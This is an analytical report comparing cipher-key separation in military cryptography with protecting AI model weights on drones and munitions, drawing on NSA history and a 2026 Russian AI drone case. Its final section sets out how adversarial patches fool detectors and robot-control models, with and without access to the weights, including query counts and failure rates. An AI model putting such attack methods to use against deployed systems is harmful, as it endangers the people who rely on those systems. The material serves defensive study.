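# Separating secret keys from fielded hardware: can AI models carried on drones, vehicles and weapons be protected like cipher machines?

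## Kerckhoffs's principle, cipher keys and model weights

Designers of military cipher equipment assume that the enemy will eventually capture a machine. They make the security of messages depend on a key, a short secret value that is kept separate from the machine and that users can change, and they treat the machine itself as expendable. Armed forces now expose trained AI models to the same risk by putting them on drones, ground vehicles and weapons that crash or go missing behind enemy lines. This report calls the vehicle or weapon that carries the model and its computer the platform. Whether the cipher designers' method can protect the model on a captured platform depends on what an AI system has in place of a key.

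### Ciphers, keys and weights

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message into an unreadable one, the cryptogram, and back again. Encryption applies the rule, and decryption reverses it. The key determines which of the rule's many possible versions the correspondents use.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), gave an example of a cipher with a short key. The sender numbers the letters of the alphabet from 0 for A to 25 for Z, writes the key repeatedly beneath the message, and adds each pair of numbers, starting again from 0 after 25. The message NOWISTHE ("now is the") becomes TODOSANE with the key GAH and OSZJWWII with the key BED. Someone who knows the rule but not the key has to search for the key, which is quick here because there are only 26³ = 17,576 three-letter keys. A modern key typically has 128 or 256 bits (binary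 digits), and even 128 bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, far too many to try.

Shannon wrote the general case as E = TᵢM, where M is the message, E the cryptogram and Tᵢ the transformation for key number i. The receiver, who has the same key, applies the inverse transformation to recover the message, M = Tᵢ⁻¹E. Shannon suggested picturing a machine that turns the message into the cryptogram, with the setting of its controls as the key. The machine provides secrecy only because the sender could have chosen other settings. A machine with one fixed setting provides none, since anyone who knows how it works can run it backwards.

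An AI model that recognises objects in a camera image works on numbers too. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by other numbers, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same, until the last layer produces a score for "truck" or "tree". The plan of the layers and their connections is the architecture, which is usually well known. The multipliers are the weights, which the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* defines as parameters optimised during training and fine-tuning. Training software sets them by running the model on a great many examples and, after each batch, adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. Two models with the same architecture can do entirely different jobs, because what a model learns in training is stored in its weights.

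### Kerckhoffs's article of 1883

The rule that security should rest on the key alone goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who was born in Holland in 1835, took French nationality in 1873 and taught German at a Paris business school. Philippe Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, found little evidence of what drew him to ciphers, but the circumstances are clearer. France had lost the war of 1870 against Prussia, and the electric telegraph was changing how armies communicated. As Guillot reads Kerckhoffs's article, the telegraph shifted the problem from hiding one message to protecting a whole communication system used by many people.

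Kerckhoffs argues in *La cryptographie militaire* that army commanders need a cipher method that will serve indefinitely, whereas a few individuals who exchange letters for a while can use any number of ingenious tricks. The commanders cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and they must never carry an object or paper that would help the enemy read an intercepted dispatch.

For such users he laid down six rules. The first is that the system must be unbreakable in practice, even if it is breakable mathematically. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. The third is that correspondents must be able to pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and to change it at will. The remaining rules concern convenience: the system must suit the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate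 it, and its use must not require mental strain or a long list of instructions. Kerckhoffs remarked that everyone agreed on the rules about convenience and that the dispute was over the first three.

People now call the second rule Kerckhoffs's principle. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern wording, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should consider everything else public knowledge.

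When Kerckhoffs wrote that a system must not require secrecy, he meant its material part, the tables, dictionaries or mechanical devices that people need to apply it. The rule does not cover the key, since a cipher without any secret would protect nothing. He saw a danger even without disloyal clerks, because if too many people hold a system that requires secrecy, it is at risk in every engagement that any of them takes part in.

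Kerckhoffs condemned the code dictionary, a book that pairs words and phrases with numbers, on this ground alone. The French army was using one at the time. Guillot describes a commercial code dictionary of 1868, by Sittler, with up to a hundred entries to a page. The sender looks up a word and telegraphs four digits, two for the page and two for the place on it. The book is both the apparatus and the secret, and Guillot points out that it protects nothing once the enemy obtains a copy. Kerckhoffs gave an example from Napoleon's war in Spain, in which a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

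Secrecy had a second drawback, which matters for anything an army wants to field in large numbers. General Lewal, one of the best-known French tacticians, wanted every commander of a column or a post to have a cipher, but with rare exceptions the French army confined ciphers to its commanders in chief. Kerckhoffs attributed this restriction to the need for secrecy, since an army will not widely issue what it cannot risk losing.

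Kerckhoffs's first rule was that the enemy must be unable to break the system in practice. Opponents argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that holds out that long is good enough, and that users can always change the key. Kerckhoffs thought this was plausible at first sight but wrong. Some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army on its way to relieve him. And once the enemy has worked out one dispatch, he can immediately read every other dispatch in the same key. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys an essential condition of any system but also, in the same sentence, an *avantage trompeur*, a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on throughout a long campaign.

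That warning gets much less attention than the second rule. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe complain that people often completely forget the clause about replacing keys. Kerckhoffs had the more practical worry that an army with the clause in its regulations may still fail to replace keys when units are scattered, out of contact or in retreat.

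### "The enemy knows the system"

Shannon made the principle an assumption of his mathematical theory. He supposed that the enemy "knows the system being used", meaning the whole family of transformations Tᵢ and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. He expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know what cipher they are facing, and gave two answers. First, the theory can account for this ignorance. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher is in use, the choice among the three is part of the key. Second, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and in the long run realistic, because a designer has to expect that the enemy will find out the system.

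Engineers seem to have worked on the same assumption. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described a conversation with a former official of the National Computer Security Center in RISKS Digest (2009), an online bulletin about computer failures. The centre was part of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for codebreaking and cipher design. The official told him that the centre's standard assumption was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin. This is a second-hand remark from an unnamed person, so it is better evidence of an attitude than of a written rule. Bellovin had also told the story two months earlier on NANOG (2009), a mailing list for network operators, where he passed on a friend's remark that insecurity is like entropy because one cannot destroy it, only move it. Cryptography moves it from the communication link to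 the key, on the assumption that a few keys are easier to guard than many kilometres of wire or radio path.

Kerckhoffs, Bellovin wrote, asked that a system remain secure even if the enemy has a copy. He did not call for publishing everything or for keeping everything secret, though people often take the principle to mean that designers must publish their systems. Once a design meets Kerckhoffs's test, hiding it does no harm and makes the enemy's work harder. Bellovin's example is the German Enigma machine of the Second World War. The British codebreakers lost time because they did not know how the keyboard was wired to the rotors, a fixed detail that was not part of the key.

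The misreading is understandable, because Kerckhoffs did urge the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that pupils could describe to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could even copy. But he was setting a test of whether the method would stay secure if it became known. Guillot points out that Kerckhoffs ended the second part of his article by praising a new cipher device that met all his rules, then declined, for reasons of propriety, to describe it.

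Bruce Schneier (2002), in his computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, treated publication as a separate decision with its own benefits and drawbacks. Publishing helps when a large community of experts can find the flaws, and when others on the same side need to build similar systems and can learn from the result. Cipher design meets both conditions. Schneier would keep missile guidance algorithms classified because he thought they failed the second, since few friendly readers could use them and potential enemies could.

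### Four conditions for separating the secret

Schneier also observed that the mathematics of ciphers lets a designer compress every secret that security requires into one key, or a few. Other systems do not allow this. His example is airline security, which has dozens of secrets, from the design of the cockpit door to the settings of the bomb detectors, and nobody knows how to reduce them to one value that an airport could change overnight. Kerckhoffs's rules and the later commentary point to four conditions that make separating the key from the machine work for ciphers: the secret is small, it can be kept apart from the machine, it is easy to replace, and the machine is of little use without it.

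The third rule requires a small key, because a person can remember only a short one. Computers have removed the need to memorize keys, but Shannon's reason for keeping them small still holds, because the key has to reach the receiver by a route the enemy cannot intercept, and such routes carry little data. In his example, a messenger carries the key while the cryptogram goes by radio.

The messenger also illustrates the separation of message and key, which travel by different paths and meet only where someone needs to decrypt. Kerckhoffs wanted commanders to carry nothing that would reveal the meaning of a dispatch. If a cipher's key was memorable, that meant carrying it in their heads. Modern equipment has to hold the key electronically while it works, so its designers add devices for loading keys and controls for erasing them (zeroization). These measures depend on the key being separable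 from the machine, which is still complete when the key is removed.

Secrets differ most in how much they cost to replace. Guillot's version of the principle is that an organisation should keep secret whatever costs least to change after a leak. Replacing a leaked design means new development, new tests and a new issue of equipment to every unit. If a key leaks, someone only has to generate a new number and distribute it, which is called rekeying. Kerckhoffs distrusted the distribution, and it remains the weak point of this condition even when generating the number costs nothing. Rekeying protects later messages, but the enemy can still read those it recorded under the compromised key.

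The last condition, that the machine be of little use without its key, is what Kerckhoffs meant by "without inconvenience", but it needs a qualification. Although a captured cipher machine does not help the enemy read its former owner's messages, if the design is good, the enemy can copy it to protect their own. Kerckhoffs was willing to accept that. The NSA was less willing. According to Schneier, it long kept its designs secret to deny its Cold War opponents the benefit of its expertise, not because its ciphers would have failed if published. Even with ciphers, then, capture does some harm, but the harm is tolerable because the messages the machine exists to protect stay secret.

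### An example fleet

A hypothetical army with 200 small reconnaissance drones illustrates these conditions. Each drone has a camera and an onboard computer, and carries a copy of the same model, which picks out vehicles and positions in the images. The model has 3 billion weights. To save memory, the army stores each weight in 4 bits, enough for 16 different values, so the weights take up 12 billion bits, or 1.5 gigabytes.

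Suppose that each drone in a fleet of 200 has a 1 per cent chance on any given day of coming down where the enemy can recover it, independently of the others. The chance that the enemy recovers at least one that day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so the story about serial number 1 describes what would happen on most days. Since the drones all carry the same weights, the enemy needs only one of them to obtain the model aboard the other 199.

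Applying Kerckhoffs's rules to this fleet requires deciding which part of a cipher system the 1.5 gigabytes correspond to, and there is a case for each of the three.

The weights resemble the cipher machine because they perform the task, are bulky, and must be copied in full onto every drone. If we treat them as the machine, the second rule applies to them directly, and the army has to be able to lose them without inconvenience.

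Model weights also resemble a message, because they are a file with valuable contents that the army can encrypt under a 128-bit key. But the recipient of a message can decrypt it behind friendly lines, whereas a drone needs its weights in usable form over enemy territory.

Schneier's test, which agrees with Shannon's treatment of an unknown cipher, is that any part of a system that must stay secret for the system to be secure is really part of the key. By this test, model weights are key material if the enemy gains something important by reading them, whatever the army calls them. They would form a key about 94 million times the length of a 128-bit one, every drone would carry an identical copy, and producing a genuinely different key would require training again. The weights would resemble the code dictionary that Kerckhoffs wanted to abolish more than a cipher key.

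The answer decides how much of the cipher designers' method an army can borrow. Are the weights the machine, the message or the key?

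## How cipher equipment is designed to be captured

American cipher equipment of the Cold War shows what it takes to keep a key separate from its machine, and what can still go wrong even then. Much of the public record comes from secret lectures that David Boak gave to new NSA employees in 1966. The agency released most of the text only decades later.

*A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), the revised text of those lectures, gives a practical reason for building machines that meet Kerckhoffs's principle. The NSA expected a design to serve for 15 to 20 years. In that time enemy troops would overrun units, aircraft would crash in hostile territory and people would defect, and the agency could not afford to replace 25,000 copies of a machine each time.

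### The life of a key

A key starts as random numbers. The NSA printed these numbers as lists or punched them into cards and paper tape. It made at least two copies of each key, one for the sender and one for the recipient, and sent them out by courier.

To limit the damage from a lost copy, the agency replaced keys often ("supersession") and gave each key only to units that had to communicate with one another ("compartmentation"). Most keys lasted 24 hours. An artillery unit in the Pacific held different codes from a similar unit in Europe, so a loss in one theatre did not affect the other. In 1965 a courier aircraft crashed with about a ton of cipher material on board. Replacing the material cost money and caused confusion, but Boak judged the effect on security negligible because none of it had come into use and the NSA issued other keys.

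The way operators loaded a key depended on the machine. On the KW-7, a teletypewriter cipher machine for field units, they set up a plugboard from a printed list. The KW-26, which served large communications centres, read a punched card. Later machines take their keys from a fill device, a small portable memory that someone loads from a key generator or a tape, carries to the machine and plugs in. After a fixed period, the operator replaces the key and destroys the old one. A knife in the KW-26 cut the card in half when the operator pulled it out, which made the key hard to reuse.

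Boak explained that users changed cipher keys every day mainly to limit what a loss could expose, rather than to prevent codebreaking. They did so even with the KO-6, a voice cipher machine whose mechanism would have run for about 33 years before repeating itself.

Satellites were an exception. Nobody could visit one to insert a new card, so the NSA built key generators whose output would not repeat for weeks, months or years. It struck each machine off its books at launch, an early example of writing off cipher equipment as it entered service. A long-lived key was tolerable because the enemy could not easily reach the satellite, which nobody can assume about a drone.

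### Erasing the key or splitting it

Capturing a cipher machine exposes any keys stored inside it. The usual remedy is zeroization, in which the machine erases its keys when an operator presses a control or a sensor detects that someone is opening the case. Erasing a few hundred bits takes an instant, but destroying the machine is surprisingly hard. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981) describes a helicopter that crashed in Vietnam and burned almost to slag. Someone recovered its NESTOR voice cipher set and cleaned it, and it ran perfectly. A cipher unit from a test missile also ran perfectly after it had made an eight-foot hole in the New Mexico desert. Designers of equipment for munitions evidently cannot count on the impact to destroy it.

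People under fire also struggle to destroy equipment. When North Korea captured the American intelligence ship USS Pueblo in 1968, the crew had a shredder, an incinerator and a few axes and sledgehammers. They could not throw equipment overboard without facing machine guns, and the NSA was later astonished to find that some of its machines floated. Its engineers later developed tiny explosive charges for the circuit boards of VINSON, the successor to NESTOR. The charges worked in tests, but the agency shelved them because of the cost and the possible delay. Boak thought the NSA was to blame for this because it had told people since 1950 that only the key mattered.

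Zeroization works only if someone acts in time or a sensor works, and Boak reported that early attempts at automatic erasure had been disappointing. X-rays or electronic probes might also recover a key without anyone opening the case. For comparison, Boak said the best safe the agency could generally afford would hold off an expert working covertly for about 30 minutes.

The crypto ignition key is a small removable token that protects a machine while it is unattended. It holds a random 128-bit number, different for each user. When the user removes the token, the machine combines its own key with the token's number, bit by bit, and keeps only the result. Two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1. With four bits instead of 128, a key of 1011 and a token number of 0110 leave 1101 in the machine. When the user puts the token back, the same operation on 1101 and 0110 restores the key,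 1011.

Neither half is useful alone. A thief who has only the machine finds 1101, but every possible key is still equally likely because each corresponds to exactly one possible token. If the thief has only the token, it is just a random number, and the user can get a new token so that the stolen one no longer works.

An improved version, for a secure telephone called the STU-II, wrote a new number to the token each time the user removed and reinserted it. If a thief copied a token, the copy stopped working once the owner next used the original. If the thief used the copy first, the owner's token failed, which revealed the intrusion. Boak recommended the device for offices that were not rigorously guarded. It protects a machine only while the token is kept elsewhere, because a working machine needs its key in readable form.

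### Sending new keys by radio

Replacing keys every day keeps couriers, tapes and fill devices on the move, and any of them can go missing. VINSON was the first system meant to avoid this by over-the-air rekeying. An operator would load each set with its own rekeying key, which would last about a month. The radio net's controller would then send new traffic keys by radio, encrypted under that rekeying key. In a typical net of 10 to 20 sets, only the controller would have key material to guard outside the machines.

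It worked in trials and in a number of nets in Europe, where the first VINSON sets went, but most users did not come to rely on it. They had been taught, under forty years of doctrine, never to leave a key in an unattended machine. So they zeroized their sets at night, kept tapes or loaded fill devices to hand, and rekeyed in the morning, and the keys remained about as easy to steal as before. The agency had hoped to need at most one fill device for every ten sets. By 1981, Boak wrote, it expected about 140,000 sets that could take keys by radio, and users had ordered some 46,000 fill devices, about one for every three sets. Kerckhoffs had doubted that an army on campaign could keep changing its keys, but these users did so faithfully and lost the security benefit because they were too cautious.

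### GPS receivers on munitions

Military GPS receivers are the closest precedent for protecting a secret on a drone, because they are carried on guided bombs, artillery shells and missiles that their owners expect to lose. GPS satellites broadcast an open civilian signal as well as encrypted signals that a receiver can use only with a current key. The encrypted signals are useful mainly because an enemy without the key cannot easily counterfeit them.

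Older military receivers needed their keys in readable form, called red keys. Someone had to take the receiver to a secure site, or a courier had to bring a secret tape and destroy it afterwards. In 2006 the United States began to require a security module called SAASM in newly fielded receivers. The module accepts black keys, which the issuing authority has already encrypted, and decrypts them internally, under a tamper-resistant coating.

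A red key must be guarded as closely as whatever it unlocks, and so must every courier's bag and fill device that holds one. A black key is useless without a module that can decrypt it, so it can travel over an ordinary network. The module is built to prevent anyone from reading the key back out, so the receiver remains unclassified even when keyed. A ground crew can therefore load a bomb, or a soldier can carry a receiver on patrol, without following the rules for secret key material.

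In 1981 Boak described an NSA plan for a programmable cipher module inside a protective membrane that would set off an alarm or disable the circuits if anyone broke through it. The price of such membranes had fallen from about $50,000 to perhaps $500. He wrote that with a good enough membrane, even a box loaded with its key might need no other protection. Each box would also contain a unique piece of key or logic, so that breaking one open would not endanger other users' traffic.

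Secrets that expire on a known date suit equipment that people expect to lose. Someone who captures a keyed GPS receiver can navigate with it until the keys expire. If he also extracts the keys from the module, he may be able to counterfeit the signal during the same period. After that he has very little, because old keys open only old navigation signals. Boak made the same point about the KI-1A, a device that aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly. Nearly 6,000 copies of its key were in circulation, far more than the NSA liked, but the agency did not care who had a key one minute after it was replaced.

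### What one captured radio exposes

The hypothetical army's drones also carry radios, and the loss of one shows how the parts of the system work together. Suppose 20 drones form one radio net. They share a traffic key that changes at midnight, and each also has its own rekeying key that changes on the first of the month. The enemy has been recording all their transmissions and recovers one drone intact at noon on the 10th. Which transmissions the enemy can read depends on what is still in the radio, and on whether the enemy has also captured the ground crew's key tape.

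| What the enemy holds | Recorded traffic he can read | Later traffic he can read |
|---|---|---|
| Radio with its keys erased | None | None |
| Radio with the day's traffic key | Since midnight | Until the other 19 drones change keys |
| Radio with the traffic key and its own rekeying key | Possibly since the 1st of the month | Until the other 19 change keys, and beyond if the controller still sends new keys to the lost drone |
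| Radio and a tape with the month's traffic keys | Every day whose key is still on the tape | The rest of the month, unless the net abandons the tape |

The third case is easy to overlook. If the controller sent each day's traffic key to this drone by radio, encrypted under its rekeying key, the enemy has recordings of those messages too. With the rekeying key he can decrypt them, recover the earlier traffic keys and read the traffic they protected. Rekeying by radio removes the tape from the field, but unless the designer takes further precautions, the enemy can use the rekeying key left on board to read recorded traffic as far back as the date that key was issued.

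Repairing the damage is simple by comparison. The controller generates a new traffic key and sends it separately to each of the 19 remaining drones, encrypted under that drone's own rekeying key. The enemy can record all 19 messages but can't decrypt them, because none was encrypted under the lost drone's key. Once the last drone has switched to the new key, the net is secure again without any change to the radios or the cipher. The enemy still has whatever he could read before the change.

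All this depends on the controller knowing about the loss. Boak found that the NSA's first judgements after an incident were usually wrong, too optimistic roughly as often as too pessimistic, and that a proper assessment could take months. Some material came back after weeks or months in hostile hands with no sign that the captors had known or cared what it was. Since keys are so easy to replace, a controller does better to change them on suspicion than to wait for confirmation.

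Smaller nets also reduce the risk to each key and the amount of traffic exposed by its loss. With the 1 per cent daily risk assumed earlier, a single key shared by all 200 drones would be in a recoverable wreck on 87 per cent of days. If the army divides the fleet into ten nets of 20, each with its own key, any one key would be in a recoverable wreck on about 18 per cent of days (1 − 0.99²⁰), and its loss would expose a tenth of the fleet's traffic. The NSA was generally comfortable with 250 to 400 holders of a key, though Boak admitted that it had tolerated a few nets of more than 2,000 and had no hard statistics behind any of these numbers.

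### Why agencies still control machines without keys

Under a strict reading of Kerckhoffs's principle, an army would not need to guard cipher machines that hold no keys. The NSA's customers noticed this and asked why they had to pay for guards and vaults if a lost machine did no harm.

Boak answered that the principle holds for a machine that works properly, but a faulty one could transmit thousands or millions of badly encrypted bits before anyone noticed, and operators made mistakes. An enemy who understood the machine could exploit lapses that he might otherwise never recognise. If he had one in his laboratory, he could also measure its faint radio and acoustic emissions and learn what to listen for outside a real communications centre. Codebreakers can hardly start on a cipher until they have worked out how it operates. The NSA could not prove any of its ciphers unbreakable except one-time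 systems, which use each piece of key only once. It could only say that its own analysts had failed to break the others.

In fiscal year 1972, the NSA counted 325 incidents in which keys went missing or unauthorised people saw them. A stolen key is of little use to someone who does not know the machine, so a secret design gives some protection after a key is compromised. The KW-7 lost that protection when North Korea captured KW-7 machines from the Pueblo. The machines alone were not enough to read American messages, because the keys kept changing, but they became useful to the Soviet Union when John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold it the keys.

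Boak had named betrayal by insiders as a likelier danger than break-ins four years before Walker's arrest in 1985. In 30 years and many thousands of suspected compromises, the NSA had no proven case of a hostile agent breaking into a vault, motor pool or guarded flight line for cipher material. It was safer for an agent to bribe someone with routine access.

There is less evidence to support the agency's other motive, denying good designs to its adversaries. Opponents of classification pointed out that the NSA had never seen a foreign country use an American cipher design, although it had lost many machines. Defenders could only reply that other countries might borrow particular techniques.

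According to Boak, this secrecy lasts longer than one might think, even though losses are inevitable. The NSA had evidence that enemies had obtained only about half of the types of machine then in use, often after years of service, and when one adversary had obtained a machine, not all the others had.

Kerckhoffs, however, complained that an army will not widely issue equipment it cannot risk losing. Fear of loss does not appear to have been the main reason NESTOR was little used, though many people blamed the rules governing classified equipment. In 1970 only about one in ten of the NSA's more than 30,000 sets was in use. A military study published in 1971 surveyed about 800 people who knew the system. Of those who answered, 76 per cent said that worry about loss did not restrict their use of it, and 8 per cent said that it did so considerably. Boak found other causes, including a shortage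 of cables, a delay before each transmission, and a portable version that weighed 54 pounds with its radio and batteries. American forces lost 1,001 NESTOR sets in Vietnam, and he found no evidence that anyone had been disciplined for it.

The complaint applies more strongly to another American policy, which was to send the oldest and least sensitive machines to places at high risk of capture. Boak wrote that this left people without good equipment in a crisis, when they needed it most. Lacking good equipment can lead to expensive losses. In late 1966 American forces were recovering only about half of the reconnaissance drones they sent over North Vietnam, each costing about $500,000. Investigators traced the problem to a radio link on which the crews discussed flight plans in a weak code. Better cipher machines, new call signs and finally NESTOR sets aboard helped cut losses to enemy action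 from as many as two or three drones a week to one or two a year, though more manoeuvrable drones and more jamming of enemy radars also contributed.

The NSA tried relaxing the rules in the 1970s, when it fielded early VINSON sets and another new voice system, PARKHILL, as unclassified but controlled items. Within a few months units had lost chips and whole machines, displayed the equipment at an open convention with Soviet visitors, and demonstrated it to boy scouts. When the agency protested, people asked why the equipment was not classified if losing it did so much harm. A 1974 exercise in Germany had also supported classification. Counter-intelligence teams posing as intruders got hold of dozens of ordinary army radios but only one NESTOR, from a jeep whose guard was struggling to survive a snowstorm. On air bases, however, similar teams talked their way to classified KI-1A sets in aircraft,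 and on one occasion crews handed over sets with the keys still in them. By 1981 the NSA had given up on leaving most tactical equipment unclassified, though Boak was sure that the idea would return.

The US government returned to this approach in 1985, when it created the category of controlled cryptographic item, which is still in use. A machine in this category is unclassified without its key, but its holders must account for it, limit access to it and report its loss. When someone loads a key in readable form, the machine takes on the key's classification. These controls add protection, but the design is meant to remain secure without them, so an army that loses an unkeyed machine does not have to replace the cipher.

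## What captured model weights reveal

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front, and exploded, killing three people. The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city, some of which had failed to explode and were largely intact. They found cameras and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian computer module that sells for a few hundred dollars, but no antenna for receiving an operator's commands. They concluded that the operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software had chosen the final target, probably the propane tanks.

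The module was not encrypted. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times report, Ukrainian officials said experts had viewed the module's terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and had learned from the code what kinds of target the drone's makers had trained it to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives the same account of the images and the code, but neither article mentions the weights.

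### Code, maps and weights

In a typical detection program, the model returns a list of boxes for each camera image, each with a category number and a confidence between 0 and 1. The code, or a settings file beside it, matches each category number to a name such as "fuel pump" or "propane tank". Anyone can read these names in a text editor, and the Ukrainian experts probably learned the target categories from a similar list. The weights are usually in a separate file of millions of numbers, and the practical way to learn from them is to run the model and study its outputs.

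The drone could not have recognised anything without weights, so they were presumably on the same module as the code and as easy to copy. The officials do not say in either account whether anyone copied the weights, ran the model or tried to deceive it. The Molniya case is therefore not evidence of what weights reveal, though it is good evidence of how much readable code reveals and that armies field AI with no protection at all.

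Investigators learned a good deal from the code alone. In the Molniya, they could read the target categories, which included petrol station infrastructure, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). Local air defence officials said the tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). By contrast, when Ukraine's military intelligence service found a Jetson Orin in Russia's new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, it could say only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *War&Sanctions*, 2026).

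Terrain images may be less sensitive than they sound. In *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, Murdoch (2026) reported a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that another Russian drone navigates by images from Google's maps, which the enemy could also download. But the choice of images shows where the operators meant the drone to fly.

Capture does not always expose the software. Russian forces took apart a Hornet, an American-made AI strike drone that Ukraine uses, but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. The article does not explain why they did not get it, and the claim comes from Ukrainian media.

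A captor who gets the weights can run the model, look for ways to deceive it, search it for traces of its training data, or work out from it how the enemy plans to fight.

### Running the model

Weights are the product of everything that went into training, including the data, the computing power and the designers' experiments. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how AI companies could protect their most advanced models. It pointed out that reproducing the weights means assembling all of this again, whereas a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use them, and might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Anyone who recovers a working drone has both, because its computer already runs the model.

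RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Models that fit on a drone can be far smaller than these. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, experimented with two detectors from the YOLO family, which is popular for aerial images. A captor could copy either one in seconds, since YOLOv3, with over 60 million weights, takes up 241 megabytes, and YOLOv11 nano, with 3 million, takes up 5 megabytes.

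A copied model's usefulness to a captor depends on whether he wants the same job done. Ukraine, for example, has little use for a model that finds propane tanks in Ukrainian cities. But a captor can retrain the model for another purpose, which takes much less data than training one from scratch. Wang and colleagues retrained a YOLOv3 model, which had learned to find cars in other aerial images, on 780 images from a camera above a side street. Its average confidence when detecting cars on that street rose from 0.83 to 0.96.

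Pre-trained models of this kind are often public, so a captor could usually do the same without the captured weights. The weights would give him a real advantage if no public model were comparable, for example because the army had trained its model on classified infrared or radar images. They might also help his engineers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them.

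### Deceiving the model

An adversarial input is an image, pattern or signal designed to make a model err. Someone with the weights has white-box access and can calculate which changes to an image will most increase the model's error, while someone with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

A toy model with four pixels shows how knowing the weights helps an attacker. Suppose the weights are 0.8, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.2, and every pixel has a brightness of 0.5. The score for "truck" is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.4. An attacker who knows the weights darkens the two pixels with positive weights by 0.2 and brightens the other two by 0.2. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.4, to 0. Without the weights, an attacker who lightens or darkens each pixel by 0.2 at random won't lower the score on average.

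In a model with many layers, software gets the same information by working backwards through the weights to compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the error L(f(x + δ), y), where f is the model, x the image and y the correct answer. He must be able to make δ physically, for example as a printed patch. Without the weights, he can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different patches and comparing the results, or he can design the patch on another model and hope it also works on the target model.

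Wang and colleagues compared attackers with and without the defender's retrained weights. Both had the pre-trained model and the defender's training images. Each had to design a single roof patch that would hide any car from an overhead camera, in varying light and at varying angles. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the cars. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.50.

| Images and training method | No patch | Patch made on the pre-trained model | Patch made on the weights in use |
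|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, ordinary retraining | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Side street, ARMOR training | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Drone over a car park, ordinary retraining | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Drone over a car park, ARMOR training | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

On the side street, with ordinary retraining, the attacker without the weights in use lowered confidence by 0.60, and the attacker with them lowered it by 0.82. The first attacker therefore achieved almost three-quarters of the effect without capturing anything. The proportion was about the same on the drone images, although there having the weights brought average confidence from just above the threshold to just below it. Results for individual cars varied widely around these averages. The test also favored the attacker without the weights by giving him the defender's training images, which few enemies would have.

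ARMOR, the researchers' own training method, blacks out the background of the training images and pastes random patches onto the cars. It reduced the damage in every case, and on the drone images an attacker with the weights had almost no advantage over one without them. The researchers also tried variations of the white-box attack on the side street, and the best one lowered confidence to 0.48. When they printed the patch made on the pre-trained model and attached it to real cars, the ordinary detector's confidence fell to 0.38, close to the 0.36 in the digital test.

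Patches also work on vision-language-action models, which control robots by turning a camera image and a written instruction into movements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often these models failed simulated tasks with a natural-looking patch in the camera's view. One model, OpenVLA, failed 23.5 per cent of its tasks with no patch, 39.5 per cent with a harmless patch, and all of them with a patch designed using its weights. With a patch designed only by submitting images and recording the movements, it failed 86.0 per cent, or 79.3 per cent if the researchers made the patch on a version trained on real-world data. A second model, π0-FAST, failed every task under both methods.

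The researchers also tried printed patches on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze while the patch was in view and carried on when they removed it. A robot with several cameras is somewhat harder to disrupt. According to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object reduced a robot's success rate by 14.3 to 18.6 per cent when only one camera could see it, and by 31.2 to 39.9 per cent when three could.

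Having the weights mostly saved Han and colleagues time. Their method reached a high success rate within minutes on one powerful processor when it had the weights, but used 204,800 queries for each patch when it didn't. In one test without the weights, using a sixteenth as many queries cut the failure rate from 100 per cent to 49. Results without the weights also depend heavily on technique. An older method with the same number of queries made OpenVLA fail 42.3 per cent of its tasks, hardly more than the harmless patch did.

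An enemy who captures a working drone can submit 200,000 images to its model, which he can't do while the drone is in flight. At ten images a second, this would take him less than six hours. Hiding the weights inside the drone will not stop him if he can still run the model.

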